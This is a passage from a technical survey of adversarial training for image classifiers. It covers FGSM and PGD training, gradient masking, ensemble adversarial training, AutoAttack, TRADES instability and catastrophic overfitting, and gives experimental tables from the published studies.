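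Label leaking doesn't explain these results. The ImageNet networks trained on perturbations aimed at the least likely class, and the MNIST networks trained on FGSM perturbations computed from the network's own prediction instead of the true label. The ratio of one-step to iterative loss still fell sharply in every MNIST architecture, and to 0% in two of them.

Two exceptions among the MNIST networks suggest what limits the effect. The nearly linear network, built only from fully connected layers, kept a ratio of 16% after adversarial training. A convolutional network kept 8% with input dropout, which blanks out a random fifth of the pixels during training, but fell to 1% without it. Tramèr and colleagues presume that the random blanking makes the training perturbations more varied. Adding input dropout to the other MNIST architectures helped only marginally. They did not use it on ImageNet,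 where earlier work had found that it reduces accuracy considerably.

In *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training*, Vivek and Babu (2020) later found that the masking developed during training. They trained a CIFAR-10 network with FGSM and measured its loss under both attacks. After 4,000 updates, FGSM and PGD raised the average loss to similar levels at ε = 8/255. After 60,000 updates, PGD raised it far more. The finished network's loss also no longer rose steadily with the size of the FGSM step, whereas the loss of a network trained on PGD did.

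### Perturbations from other networks

Gradient masking damages only the gradient of the network under attack, so an attacker can get around it by computing the perturbation on a different network. Tramèr and colleagues measured error rates on 10,000 ImageNet test images, again with ε = 16/256 and the least-likely-class attack. The table gives the highest error caused by a one-step perturbation from any of four other networks, and the errors from two more white-box attacks.

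| Network | No attack | One step, own gradient | One step, another network's gradient | Random step, then own gradient | Two steps, own gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 43.8% | 80.0% | 86.3% |
| Inception v3, adversarial | 22.0% | 26.6% | 36.3% | 64.8% | 58.3% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ordinary | 19.6% | 50.7% | 38.0% | 56.3% | 69.9% |
| Inception ResNet v2, adversarial | 19.8% | 21.4% | 31.0% | 37.5% | 41.6% |

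Against the ordinary networks, the attack works best when it uses the target's own gradient. Against the adversarially trained networks, perturbations from another network work better. On the adversarially trained Inception v3, the white-box attack adds 4.6 points to the clean error, while the transferred perturbations add 14.3. On Inception ResNet v2, they add 1.6 and 11.2 points, respectively. The 2014 MNIST network had shown the same reversal on a much smaller scale. In both cases, it means that the white-box attack missed errors.

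The table shows that the network's high accuracy against its own one-step perturbations did not carry over to perturbations made using other networks. This contradicts Kurakin and colleagues' hope that adversarial training would indirectly provide robustness to black-box attacks. Adversarial training still helped somewhat. Of 20 black-box attacks built on three further networks, the most damaging caused 51.2% error on the ordinary Inception v3 and 40.8% on the adversarially trained one.

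The same experiment tested whether the perturbations had also become weaker against other networks. An ordinary Inception v4 misclassified 39.2% of images perturbed using the ordinary Inception v3, but only 31.1% of those perturbed using the adversarially trained version. With Inception ResNet v2 as the source, adversarial training lowered the error rate from 36.6% to 30.9%. Inception v4 had no adversarial training, so it could not have learned to resist these perturbations. The drop is therefore what a degenerate minimum would predict, but not what overfitting to the training attack would.

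### A random step before the gradient

If the misleading slope is confined to the immediate surroundings of the image, an attacker can step away from the image before computing the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues did this with one random move of size α followed by one gradient step with the rest of the budget:

x′ = x + α · sign(random normal vector),
x_adv = x′ + (ε − α) · sign(gradient of L at x′).

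The attack is called R+FGSM and, like FGSM, needs one gradient. In the ImageNet tests, the random step α was half of the budget ε, so a coordinate moved by the full budget if the random sign and the gradient sign agreed, and returned to its original value if they disagreed.

On a linear model, the randomised attack would raise the loss by an average of (ε − α) times the sum of the absolute gradient coordinates, half as much as FGSM, because the random step has no effect on average. Yet it caused more errors than FGSM on every ImageNet network in the table, including the ordinary ones, so real loss surfaces are evidently curved near the data even without adversarial training. The increase was much larger with adversarial training, and on the adversarially trained Inception v3 the error rose from 26.6% with FGSM to 64.8% with the randomised attack.

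An early version of the paper reports that plain FGSM with a step of ε − α is weaker than FGSM with the full ε on every model tested. The shorter gradient step therefore can't explain the randomized attack's strength by itself, and the new location must matter. The one-dimensional parabola in the example can't show this effect, since FGSM with a step of 0.5 would have landed on the worst point there without any randomness. The parabola does illustrate how a step can overshoot, but the networks also seem to have sharper irregularities close to the image.

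On the adversarially trained Inception v3, the randomised attack even beat a two-step gradient attack, by 64.8% to 58.3%. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that the gradients at the data points are worse than random directions for finding adversarial examples. This holds only for that network, since the two-step attack did better on the adversarially trained Inception ResNet v2, by 41.6% to 37.5%.

The randomised attack also restored the normal pattern, in which white-box attacks are stronger than black-box ones. It caused 64.8% error when computed on the adversarially trained Inception v3 itself, and at most 34.0% when computed on other networks. It is less useful to a black-box attacker than plain one-step perturbations, because the random step makes transfer worse.

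Tramèr and colleagues then trained a network on MNIST for 100 epochs using the stronger attack, FGSM with a random step, since it takes no more computation than FGSM alone. The network classified more than 90% of the randomised examples correctly, but its accuracy under 20-step PGD was 18.0%. The random step had made the one-step attack much better at exposing masked gradients, but in this version it did not make the attack good to train on.

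### Does a stronger attack remove the problem?

The argument about two minima also applies in principle to multi-step training, since PGD computes its perturbations from the weights too, but in practice it is harder for a network to defeat an attack that recomputes the gradient after every small step. Tramèr and colleagues treat a stronger training attack as one solution and object mainly to the amount of computation it requires.

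Li, Chen and colleagues (2019) claim in *On Norm-Agnostic Robustness of Adversarial Training* that multi-step training also reaches a degenerate minimum. Their attack averages gradients over random points near the current one and then takes PGD steps. They tested it on an MNIST network trained on PGD perturbations of at most 0.3 per pixel. When they instead limited the perturbation's Euclidean length to 4.0, the network's accuracy was 92.8% under ordinary PGD and 0.0% under their attack.

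This is a serious failure of robustness, but only weak evidence for a degenerate minimum as described in 2017. The Euclidean limit allows single pixels to change by more than 0.3, which the training objective never covered. Under the limit used in training, the new attack barely improved on PGD, leaving accuracy at 91.3% compared with 92.5% under PGD. PGD had apparently come close to the maximum it was meant to approximate. Li and colleagues also report seeing nothing similar on CIFAR-10.

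### Ensemble adversarial training

The other solution, ensemble adversarial training, is to add perturbations generated on other networks, whose weights stay fixed throughout training. Changes to the trained network's weights cannot make those perturbations weaker. Because adversarial examples transfer between networks, the perturbations should still approximate the inner maximum fairly well. The "ensemble" is the collection of attack sources, and the finished classifier is a single network.

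For each batch, Tramèr and colleagues picked the source of the perturbations at random from the network being trained and two or three fixed ones. They replaced half of the batch with one-step examples from that source. A developer can compute the fixed networks' gradients once, in advance, so a batch needs less computation on average than in plain one-step training. But training took longer to converge. Inception v3 needed 280 passes through the data, compared with 187 in the 2016 experiment. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to the harder examples and smaller batches.

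They tested the resulting models on perturbations from three networks that were not used in training. The last column gives the error under the most damaging of the 20 black-box attacks.

| Network | Training | No attack | One step, white-box | Strongest black-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | Ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Inception v3 | One-step | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
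| Inception v3 | Ensemble, two fixed networks | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Inception v3 | Ensemble, three fixed networks | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | Ordinary | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | One-step | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | Ensemble, two fixed networks | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

Ensemble training cut the black-box error by about seven points for each architecture but raised the error on clean images by up to about two points. Adding a third fixed network barely helped against black-box attacks and raised the white-box error from 30.0% to 43.3%, because the network then trained on fewer of its own perturbations. Tramèr and colleagues infer that the benefit comes mainly from separating the attack from the weights being trained, and much less from the variety of sources.

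The separation also reduced the masking. The ratio of one-step to iterative loss recovered to 13% and 18% in the two Inception v3 networks and to 14% in Inception ResNet v2. Two gradient steps again did more damage than a random step followed by one gradient step.

Another test searched for up to 100 mutually orthogonal perturbations, all aligned with the gradient, that fool a network on the same image. It used 500 correctly classified images. At budgets of 10 and above on the 255-point scale, the search found none for about 80% of images on the one-step-trained Inception v3, and at least 90 for most of the remaining images. Because the search relies on the gradient, masking may have hidden errors on some of the 80%. After ensemble training, only a small fraction of images had such large sets of perturbations.

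In the white-box setting, iterative attacks and the random-step attack still caused about as many errors as after plain one-step training. Reducing masking therefore does not by itself make a network robust to white-box attacks, and the method helps only if the attacker has no access to the weights.

For such attackers, Tramèr and colleagues offer a guarantee, which they adapt from the theory of training on one kind of data and testing on another. With a large enough training set, and with high probability,

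loss under a future attack ≤ training loss on the fixed attacks + disc + a small remainder.

The term disc measures how differently pairs of models can rank under the fixed attacks and under the future attack. It is small if a model that resists the fixed attacks better than another also resists the future attack better. The remainder shrinks as the training set grows. The bound therefore guarantees little against an attack unlike those used in training, and an attacker can design such an attack.

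The Inception ResNet v2 network initially did very well, ranking first among 70 entries in the opening round of a 2017 competition on defences, held with the NIPS machine-learning conference. It scored 95.3% against the other entrants' black-box attacks, while the runner-up scored 89.9%. The organisers had chosen easy images, on which the network's accuracy without an attack was 97.9%. The team then published the network, giving attackers its weights, but most of the final entries still built on it.

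The final round also showed that a defence with high average accuracy can still fail against some attacks. The winning defence, which removed noise from the images, averaged 95.3% but fell to 11.8% under some attacks. The entry with the highest worst-case accuracy randomly altered each image before passing it to the published network, and kept at least 53.6% accuracy against every submitted attack.

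Researchers then found perturbations that transfer better by adding momentum to the iterative attacks, varying the image during the search, or relying more on the gradient that flows through skip connections (shortcuts that carry a signal past some of a network's layers). In a note of April 2020, Tramèr and colleagues report that the best of these attacks cut the accuracy of their most robust network to 22% at ε = 16/255, whereas the strongest of their own black-box attacks had left it at 73%. Ensemble adversarial training still gave some protection against the new attacks. But by then other researchers had made multi-step training work on ImageNet, with some white-box robustness, and the note describes ensemble adversarial training as superseded.

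## Multi-step training and the tests that expose false robustness, from 2017

Ensemble training kept the training attack strong by using gradients from other networks. In June 2017, a month after Tramèr and colleagues released that method, Mądry and colleagues strengthened the attack itself. They first had to show that the inner maximisation is tractable, because earlier researchers had doubted this and used the linear approximation instead.

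### A hundred thousand starting points

A deep network's loss has many local maxima inside the box, and an attack that follows gradients ends up near one of them. To see how much the starting point matters, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five test images from MNIST and CIFAR-10. The final losses for each image clustered tightly, with no outliers, for both ordinarily trained and PGD-trained networks.

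The runs ended at different maxima, which were about as far apart as random points in the box and at angles of nearly 90 degrees to each other. Along the straight line between two maxima, the loss dipped but stayed well above the loss at a random point. An attack needs to find only one harmful perturbation, and the box seems to contain a great many that are about equally harmful.

From this they conjectured that a network robust to PGD is robust to every first-order attack, meaning any attack that relies only on gradients of the loss. They compared this to cryptography, where a system needs to be secure only against attackers with limited computing power.

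If a random start had probability q of leading to a much higher maximum, the chance of never seeing one in 100,000 restarts would be (1 − q)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, which is below 5% once q exceeds about 3 in 100,000. The restarts are therefore strong evidence about PGD on those five images, but they provide little evidence about attacks that search in some other way, and Mądry and colleagues concede that isolated, much higher maxima may exist.

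### The same networks under two training attacks

They then used three methods to train each of two CIFAR-10 networks, one with layers ten times wider than the other. The table gives test accuracy at a perturbation size of 8/255. The fifth column uses the randomised attack of Tramèr and colleagues, which makes a small random move and then takes one gradient step.

| Network | Training | Clean | FGSM | Random step, then FGSM | PGD-7 | PGD-20 |
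|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Ordinary | 92.7% | 27.5% | 19.6% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| Simple | FGSM | 87.4% | 90.9% | 90.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Simple | PGD | 79.4% | 51.7% | 55.9% | 47.1% | 43.7% |
| Wide | Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 25.1% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| Wide | FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 95.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wide | PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 60.3% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

This is the clearest demonstration of the failure so far, because only the training attack differs within each group of three. FGSM training produced the best FGSM scores and the worst PGD scores, slightly below those of the ordinary networks. Using a wider network did not help FGSM training. With PGD training, the wider network scored 7.9 points higher than the narrower one on clean images and 2.1 points higher under PGD-20.

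The randomised attack revealed the false robustness of the adversarially trained Inception v3, but it barely changes the scores of the FGSM-trained networks. A single gradient taken a small distance from the image was evidently still misleading, so an evaluator who relied on that attack would have judged both networks robust.

The training loss gives no warning either. For the simple network it ended at 0.0115 under FGSM training and 1.11 under PGD training, so a developer who compared the two numbers would have kept the network with no robustness. (The wide network's PGD training loss was only 0.0218, although its PGD-20 accuracy on test images was 45.8%. That gap is between training images and new ones, and is a separate problem.)

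On MNIST with ε = 0.3, an FGSM-trained network correctly classified 99.9% of FGSM images, 92.9% of clean images and 0.0% of 40-step PGD images. The same architecture trained on PGD reached 98.8% on clean images, 95.6% under FGSM and 89.3% under PGD with 100 steps and 20 restarts, the hardest attack tested. Very small MNIST networks failed to learn from PGD and gave the same answer for every image, although they became accurate with ordinary training.

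Mądry and colleagues attribute the FGSM result to label leaking, in which the attack produces such a restricted set of examples that the network can overfit to them. They draw this conclusion only for large ε.

### Why several steps are harder to defeat, and why they can still fail

Plain FGSM measures the slope at one point per image, the image itself. Training can defeat it by bending the loss around that point. PGD-7 measures the slope at seven points. The first is random and changes every time the image comes up in training, and each later point depends on the slopes before it. To mislead such an attack, the loss would need bad slopes over much of the box, which is a lot to arrange by accident. It is not impossible, though, and one coordinate is enough to show how it can happen. Suppose that moving by δ changes the loss by

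δ − 0.03 sin(100δ), with ε = 0.1 and the angle in radians.

Overall the loss rises to the right and reaches its maximum of about 0.116 at δ = 0.1, but the ripple makes the slope at zero 1 − 3 = −2. FGSM therefore jumps to δ = −0.1, where the loss is 0.116 lower than on the clean input. PGD from the centre with steps of 0.025 moves to −0.025, where the slope is positive, so it steps back to zero and keeps alternating between these two points no matter how many steps it takes.

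About one random start in eight falls on the last upward stretch of this loss, which leads to the true maximum, so 20 random restarts would all miss it only about 7% of the time. The model would therefore seem robust to an evaluator who ran PGD once from the clean input, but a few dozen random restarts would show that it isn't.

Mądry and colleagues found a real case in their own MNIST network. Its first layer had learned to act as a set of thresholds that output zero while a pixel stays below a certain value, so the slope there is zero. When they limited the Euclidean length of the perturbation, PGD could not find errors even at a length of 4.5, where the changes are large enough to alter what a person sees. An attack that uses only the network's decisions showed that the network was much more brittle. Their original claim still held, since it covered only changes of at most 0.3 per pixel.

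### PGD training reaches ImageNet

Multi-step training on ImageNet remained an open question until Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) tried it in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*. Training Inception v3 took about six days on 53 machines with one GPU each. They trained on a mix of clean and PGD images, aimed every attack at a chosen wrong class, and tested with budgets up to 16/255 and at most ten steps. Under the worst white-box attack they tried, top-1 accuracy was 0.7% for ordinary training, 1.5% for the one-step training of 2016, 1.3% for ensemble training and 3.9% for PGD training.

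PGD training converged at this scale, but the gain was small. They reported a much higher figure, 27.9%, for their own addition, logit pairing, which penalises the network when its raw class scores for a clean image and its attacked version differ. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024) recounts that later analyses found logit pairing leads to overestimated robustness, and that researchers abandoned it over gradient masking. A ten-step attack had not been enough to reveal the overestimate. Other groups had made multi-step training work at this scale by 2020.

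### Measuring what an attack misses

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, give the problem a name and a formula. Call the average worst-case loss in the box the true adversarial risk, and the average loss at the points some attack f finds the surrogate risk. Then

obscurity to f = true adversarial risk − surrogate risk.

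Obscurity is never negative, and any stronger attack gives a lower bound on it. Measured in accuracy instead of loss, the wide FGSM-trained network's obscurity to FGSM is at least 95.1 points, because a stronger attack reduces its accuracy from 95.1% to zero.

To obtain such bounds, they used SPSA, an attack that needs no gradients. It draws a random vector v whose coordinates are all +1 or −1, measures the objective at x + cv and x − cv for a small c, and divides the difference by 2c. Multiplying the result by v gives a rough estimate of the gradient. The attack averages many of these estimates and then takes a step, much as PGD does. Because it compares points a finite distance apart, fine ripples affect the estimate less. In the rippled example with c = 0.05, the estimated slope at zero is +1.58, while the exact slope is −2, and steps of 0.025 then lead to the maximum at 0.1.

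PixelDefend, a defence that cleans up images with a generative model, kept 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under FGSM examples transferred from the undefended network. SPSA reduced that to 10%. The noise-removing defence that won the 2017 competition scored 75% on ImageNet at ε = 2 under transferred examples. Its accuracy fell to 0% when Uesato and colleagues ran PGD through the denoiser and the classifier together.

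The PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network scored 47% under PGD and 51% under SPSA, and SPSA succeeded where PGD had failed on only 0.2% of images. The paper calls this far from conclusive evidence of robustness, which seems right. SPSA was the weaker attack here, so its failure to find more errors is weaker evidence than its successes elsewhere.

### The warning signs

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on designs that made their gradients useless, and the researchers broke six of these completely and one partially. The other two used adversarial training. The PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031, and the cascade method of Na and colleagues kept 15% at 0.015.

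They also listed five behaviours that suggest masked gradients. All of them are results that a competent search should not produce.

| Warning sign | Why it is suspicious | Evidence from one-step training |
|---|---|---|
| One step does more damage than many | Many steps should reach at least as high a loss | Absent on MNIST and CIFAR-10, where PGD leaves 0.0% |
| Black-box attacks beat white-box ones | An attacker who has the weights can use the same examples | Present when the white-box attack is FGSM |
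| A huge budget leaves some inputs unbroken | The attacker could erase the image | Present in early work tested only with FGSM |
| Random sampling finds errors that gradients miss | Gradients should guide the search better than chance | A random step before the gradient helped greatly on ImageNet, hardly at all on CIFAR-10 |
| A larger budget does not raise the error | The larger box contains the smaller one | Present under one-step attacks on ImageNet in 2016 |

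The sign at the top of the table detects networks on which the iterative attack gets stuck. It usually misses FGSM-trained networks, because on those the one-step attack fails and the iterative one works. FGSM doing less damage than PGD is the expected order, so an evaluator who runs both has to look at the size of the gap.

The clearest sign of false robustness in the data of Mądry and colleagues is that a black-box attack worked better than a white-box one. Their wide FGSM-trained network correctly classified 95.1% of the FGSM examples built on itself but only 53.7% of those built on an ordinarily trained copy, the same reversal that Tramèr and colleagues had measured on ImageNet. Accuracy was 92.2% on examples built on another FGSM-trained copy, so an evaluator who transferred examples only between networks trained in the same way would have missed nearly all of the problem.

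A reversal of a few points is weaker evidence of false robustness, because it can also occur in a network that had no adversarial training. The ordinary wide network scored 4.1% under its own PGD-7 examples and 0.0% under those from an independent copy.

As an example of implausibly high accuracy at a huge perturbation budget, Mądry and colleagues cite earlier one-step work by Uri Shaham's group, which reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7 of the pixel range. An attacker who may change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into the same uniform grey, and no classifier can correctly label 70% of identical grey pictures drawn from many classes. The reported accuracy therefore reflects how poorly FGSM searches for adversarial examples at that budget.

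Higher accuracy under attack than on clean images is another sign of false robustness. The perturbation budget always permits leaving the image unchanged, so a competent attack can't raise accuracy above its clean level. Both FGSM-trained CIFAR-10 networks scored higher under attack, the wide one by 4.8 points.

These checks can expose false robustness, but they can't prove that a network is robust. Athalye and colleagues warn that their list may not cover all cases of masking, and a network that shows none of the signs may still have errors that every attack so far has missed. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) calls robustness a negative goal because the defender has to show that no attack works. Its co-authors include Goodfellow, Kurakin and Mądry, so the people behind both kinds of training agreed on how to test them.

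Carlini and colleagues mainly ask for adaptive attacks, which the evaluator designs with full knowledge of the defence and why standard attacks might fail on it. Running even the best existing attacks at their default settings is not enough, because their inventors tuned them on older defences. Testing an FGSM-trained network only with FGSM falls far short of this standard. Carlini and colleagues also ask attackers to stay within the limits the defender stated. The Euclidean attacks on the MNIST network went outside those limits, so they revealed something new about the network but did not refute the defender's claim.

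### AutoAttack

Adaptive attacks take skill and time to design, and two researchers may design very different ones for the same network. In 2020 Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein released AutoAttack, which leaves researchers fewer choices. It runs four attacks that need no tuning and counts an image as correctly classified only if all four fail.

APGD-CE is PGD on the usual cross-entropy loss, with a step size that adjusts automatically during the search. It reveals when a network looked robust because an earlier attack used a bad step size or too few steps.

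APGD-DLR runs the same search on a different loss, the difference of logits ratio. With z for the raw class scores and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ for the highest and third-highest of them, the loss is

−(z_y − highest score among the other classes) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎).

The division is needed because overconfidence alone can make a network's gradients vanish. If the scores are (3, 1, 0) and the first class is correct, the cross-entropy is 0.17 and has a usable slope. Multiplying every score by 20 leaves the network's decisions unchanged, but it pushes the probability of the first class so close to 1 that ordinary computer arithmetic rounds the loss and its gradient to zero. The ratio is −2/3 in both cases.

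FAB, like DeepFool, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. Because it doesn't maximize a loss, it can succeed where the shape of the loss surface makes the two PGD variants fail, though it still needs gradients.

Square Attack is a black-box attack that doesn't use gradients. It changes square patches of the image at random and keeps a change if it makes the network's output worse. When it finds more errors than the white-box gradient attacks do, gradient masking is the likely cause.

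Testing plain FGSM training doesn't require AutoAttack, since PGD already reduces the CIFAR-10 networks' accuracy to zero. AutoAttack matters for methods that appear robust under PGD.

### A multi-step method that passes PGD and fails AutoAttack

TRADES, a method from 2019, is one of the standard baselines for adversarial training. It minimises

cross-entropy on the clean image + β · max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of KL( f(x), f(x + δ) ),

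where f gives the network's class probabilities, KL measures how far the attacked prediction has moved from the clean one, and β sets the weight of robustness. The training attack takes many steps, ten of 2/255 in the experiments of Li and colleagues, who trained ResNet-18 networks at 8/255. Two of their CIFAR-100 runs had identical settings and different random seeds.

| Run | Clean | PGD-10 | APGD-CE | APGD-DLR | FAB | Square | AutoAttack |
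|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.6% | 24.4% | 23.9% | 21.3% | 21.7% | 24.3% | 20.3% |
| Unstable | 55.9% | 28.7% | 19.2% | 18.9% | 19.2% | 12.2% | 10.4% |

The unstable run has higher clean and PGD-10 accuracy than the other run, but only about half its accuracy under AutoAttack. Square Attack accounts for most of the difference. Without it, the lowest accuracy under any single attack would have been 18.9%.

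How often this happens depends on the settings. Li and colleagues counted a run as unstable if PGD-10 accuracy exceeded Square Attack accuracy by at least 8 points. On CIFAR-100 with β = 3, all ten runs with batches of 128 images were unstable, compared with seven of ten with 256 and none with 512. With β = 6, one of 30 runs was unstable, and with β = 1, all were. Instability was much rarer on CIFAR-10, with one unstable run out of six at β = 1 and none at higher values. These results justify checking each TRADES network but not dismissing the method.

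The symptoms resemble those of FGSM training. When a run became unstable, accuracy on attacked training images jumped, and in some epochs it exceeded accuracy on clean ones. Li and colleagues suspect that the cause is the training attack, which pushes the attacked prediction away from the clean prediction and never uses the label. When they replaced it with ordinary PGD on the true label, the overestimation disappeared, though clean accuracy fell by about three points. In 2016, the suspected cause was the attack's use of the true label, and the proposed fix was to stop using it, so the label is unlikely to fully explain either case.

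They tracked the masking with a measure of whether the attack has converged. With g for the gradient at the point where the attack stops and δ for the perturbation there, the measure is

ε‖g‖₁ − g · δ,

which is the rise in loss that the tangent at that point still promises elsewhere in the box. It is zero when the attack has nothing left to gain locally. In the rippled example, PGD stuck at the centre has a value of 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, a clear sign of trouble. But the value is also zero at the lower peak near δ = 0.05, so a low reading does not prove that the attack found the maximum.

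Some unstable runs recovered on their own after one unusually large weight update. Li and colleagues imitated this by adding noise to the first ten batches of an epoch whenever the measure had crossed a threshold in the previous epoch. The repaired runs averaged 24.5% under PGD-10 and 20.0% under AutoAttack, similar to the regular runs.

### Evaluation in 2026

Current comparisons of one-step methods use both PGD and AutoAttack. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, reimplemented more than twenty fast training methods and tested each with PGD-10, PGD-20, PGD-50, AutoAttack and an attack called CR, over three random seeds. They describe RobustBench, a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack, as the most widely adopted framework, but object that its entries differ in architecture, training time and extra data, all of which their own benchmark holds fixed.

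On CIFAR-10, most methods score 2 to 6 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD-50. AutoAttack is a stronger search, so this gap doesn't necessarily indicate masking. The exception is ELLE, a one-step method that encourages local linearity. It averaged 47.2% under PGD-50 and 32.5% under AutoAttack, where the standard deviation across the three seeds was 25.3 points. The AutoAttack figures are consistent with two runs at about 47% and one at about 3%. If that low-scoring run was also the outlier under PGD-50, it still scored roughly 37% there.

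The benchmark also has a weakness in how it selects networks. For every run, Pan and Yao keep the version of the network with the highest PGD-10 accuracy on held-out images and apply AutoAttack only to that one. Li and colleagues also selected their TRADES networks by PGD-10 accuracy, and in the unstable run they ended up with a network with masked gradients. Running AutoAttack at the end reveals such a mistake, but a better version from earlier in the same run may already be gone.

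## The random start and the discovery of sudden collapse, 2020

PGD training had held up under the tests that broke most other defences, and the main complaint was how much compute it needed. In 2019, Shafahi and colleagues proposed "free" adversarial training, which avoided most of that compute. In 2020, Wong and colleagues asked why free training worked when FGSM training did not, and their answer revived one-step training.

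### Free adversarial training

The backward pass that updates the weights already runs through almost the whole network, so extending it to the image takes little extra computation. Free training gets both gradients from one pass:

```
δ = 0
for each batch (x, y):
    repeat m times:
        compute both gradients of L(θ, x + δ, y) in one backward pass
        θ = θ − η · gradient with respect to θ
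        δ = clip(δ + ε · sign(gradient with respect to x), −ε, ε)
```

Shafahi and colleagues take one attack step with each weight update. They replay each batch m times so that each image receives several steps, and they divide the number of epochs by m to keep the total number of updates the same. The attack on a new batch starts from the perturbation left over from the previous batch, which contained different images.

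On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, free training with m = 8 reached 46.3% accuracy under PGD-20 with 10 restarts, compared with 45.5% for the PGD-7 network of Mądry and colleagues. Free training took about a seventh of the time. On ImageNet at 2/255, a network trained with m = 4 reached 43.4% under PGD-50 after less than 50 hours of training on four GPUs. At 4/255, PGD-2 training reached 36.3% and free training 31.8%, but PGD-2 training took about 3.5 times as long.

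### A random start for FGSM

The free loop looks very much like FGSM training, since each attack step has the full size ε and the weights change after every step. Wong and colleagues noticed that the main difference was the starting point, which in free training is rarely zero. They saw little reason why a perturbation built for other images should be a good place to start, so they guessed that any non-zero start would do and drew one at random:

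δ⁰ = a uniform random point in the box,
δ = clip( δ⁰ + α · sign(gradient of L at x + δ⁰), −ε, ε ).

FGSM with a random start is PGD with a single large step, and it needs no more gradient computations than plain FGSM. The experiments used a ResNet-18, a standard mid-sized image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255 and attacked with PGD-50-10 (50 steps and 10 random restarts). The figures are averages over three random seeds.

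| Training attack | Step | Clean | PGD-50-10 | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, zero start | 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 |
| FGSM, start from the previous batch's perturbation | 8/255 | 86.02% | 42.37% | 12.2 |
| FGSM, random start | 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.3 |
| FGSM, random start | 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |
| FGSM, random start | 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 |
| Free, m = 8 | 8/255 | 78.38% | 46.18% | 20.9 |
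| PGD-7 | – | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |

Training from a zero start failed as Mądry and colleagues had reported, with 0% robust accuracy. Switching to a random start, with no other change, raised it to 44%, and a slightly longer step added two points. In a finer sweep of step sizes, robust accuracy peaked at 10/255 and fell to 0% beyond 11/255.

Wong and colleagues concluded that FGSM with a random start is as effective as PGD training. They compared their result with the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues had published, which came from a different network and a weaker attack, PGD-20 without restarts. Wong and colleagues' own PGD-7 run used the same network as their one-step runs and was tested with the same attack, and it scored 4.6 points higher than the best of them. Their table supports a more modest claim, that one-step training came within five points of PGD training in less than a fifth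 of the time. Li, Wang and colleagues raised this objection a few months later in *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020). They gave PGD training a longer schedule and stopped it at its best point, and it reached 51.7%, while one-step training with a random start reached 46.1%.

Wong and colleagues reached 45% robust accuracy in 6.3 minutes on one graphics card, where the original PGD code needed 4,966 minutes on the same hardware, a factor of about 780. Much of this speed-up came from techniques used in DAWNBench, a competition in fast training, including half-precision arithmetic and a learning rate that rises and falls once within a few dozen epochs. With the same techniques and the same ResNet-18, PGD-7 training reached 45% in 17.5 minutes, so the one-step attack itself accounts for a factor of about 2.8.

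Tramèr and colleagues had trained on FGSM with a random step in 2017 without gaining much robustness to PGD. Wong and colleagues attributed this to the random start and the gradient step, each of which the 2017 method had fixed at half the perturbation budget. Over ten seeds on MNIST at ε = 0.3, the 2017 method averaged 34.6% robust accuracy, with a standard deviation of 36.1 points. Drawing the start uniformly from the full range of allowed perturbations raised the average to 72.9%. Also using the full step size raised it to 86.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.75 points.

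### ImageNet, and an exact check on MNIST

On ImageNet, Wong and colleagues compared FGSM training from a random start with free training, testing both against PGD-50-10. Their method reached 43.4% accuracy at 2/255 and 30.2% at 4/255, while free training reached 43.3% and 31.1%. It trained in 12 hours instead of 52, but free training kept between 3.5 and 5 points more clean accuracy. They did not train an ImageNet network with PGD, so these results only show that their method roughly matches free training. The PGD-2 result of Shafahi and colleagues suggests that PGD training would have done better at 4/255.

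By 2020, readers had good reason to suspect that PGD was simply failing to find the errors of a network trained on FGSM. Wong and colleagues addressed this by formally verifying two small MNIST networks, one trained on 40-step PGD and one on FGSM with a random start, both at ε = 0.3. They wrote each network as a mixed-integer linear program, a type of optimisation problem that a solver can solve exactly. For each image, the solver either finds a perturbation that changes the network's answer or proves that none exists. Masked gradients can't inflate the result, because the proof doesn't depend on whether an attack succeeds.

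At ε = 0.1, the verified accuracy was 96.8% for the FGSM-trained network and 96.7% for the PGD-trained one. This is the strongest evidence that one-step training can produce real robustness, though it covers only small networks and a third of the perturbation size used in training. At ε = 0.3 the programs became too large to solve, so the evidence there again comes from an attack. Under PGD, the FGSM-trained network had 88.8% accuracy and the PGD-trained one 89.9%. The method could not handle CIFAR-10 networks.

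### Catastrophic overfitting

If one-step training can work, the earlier failures need an explanation. Wong and colleagues tracked the zero-start run and found that the network at first became reasonably robust to PGD. Then, within a couple of epochs, its accuracy under PGD fell to 0%, while its error on FGSM examples kept decreasing. They named this catastrophic overfitting. Andriushchenko and Flammarion recorded a similar run at 8/255, in which accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to 0.0% at around epoch 23 and accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%.

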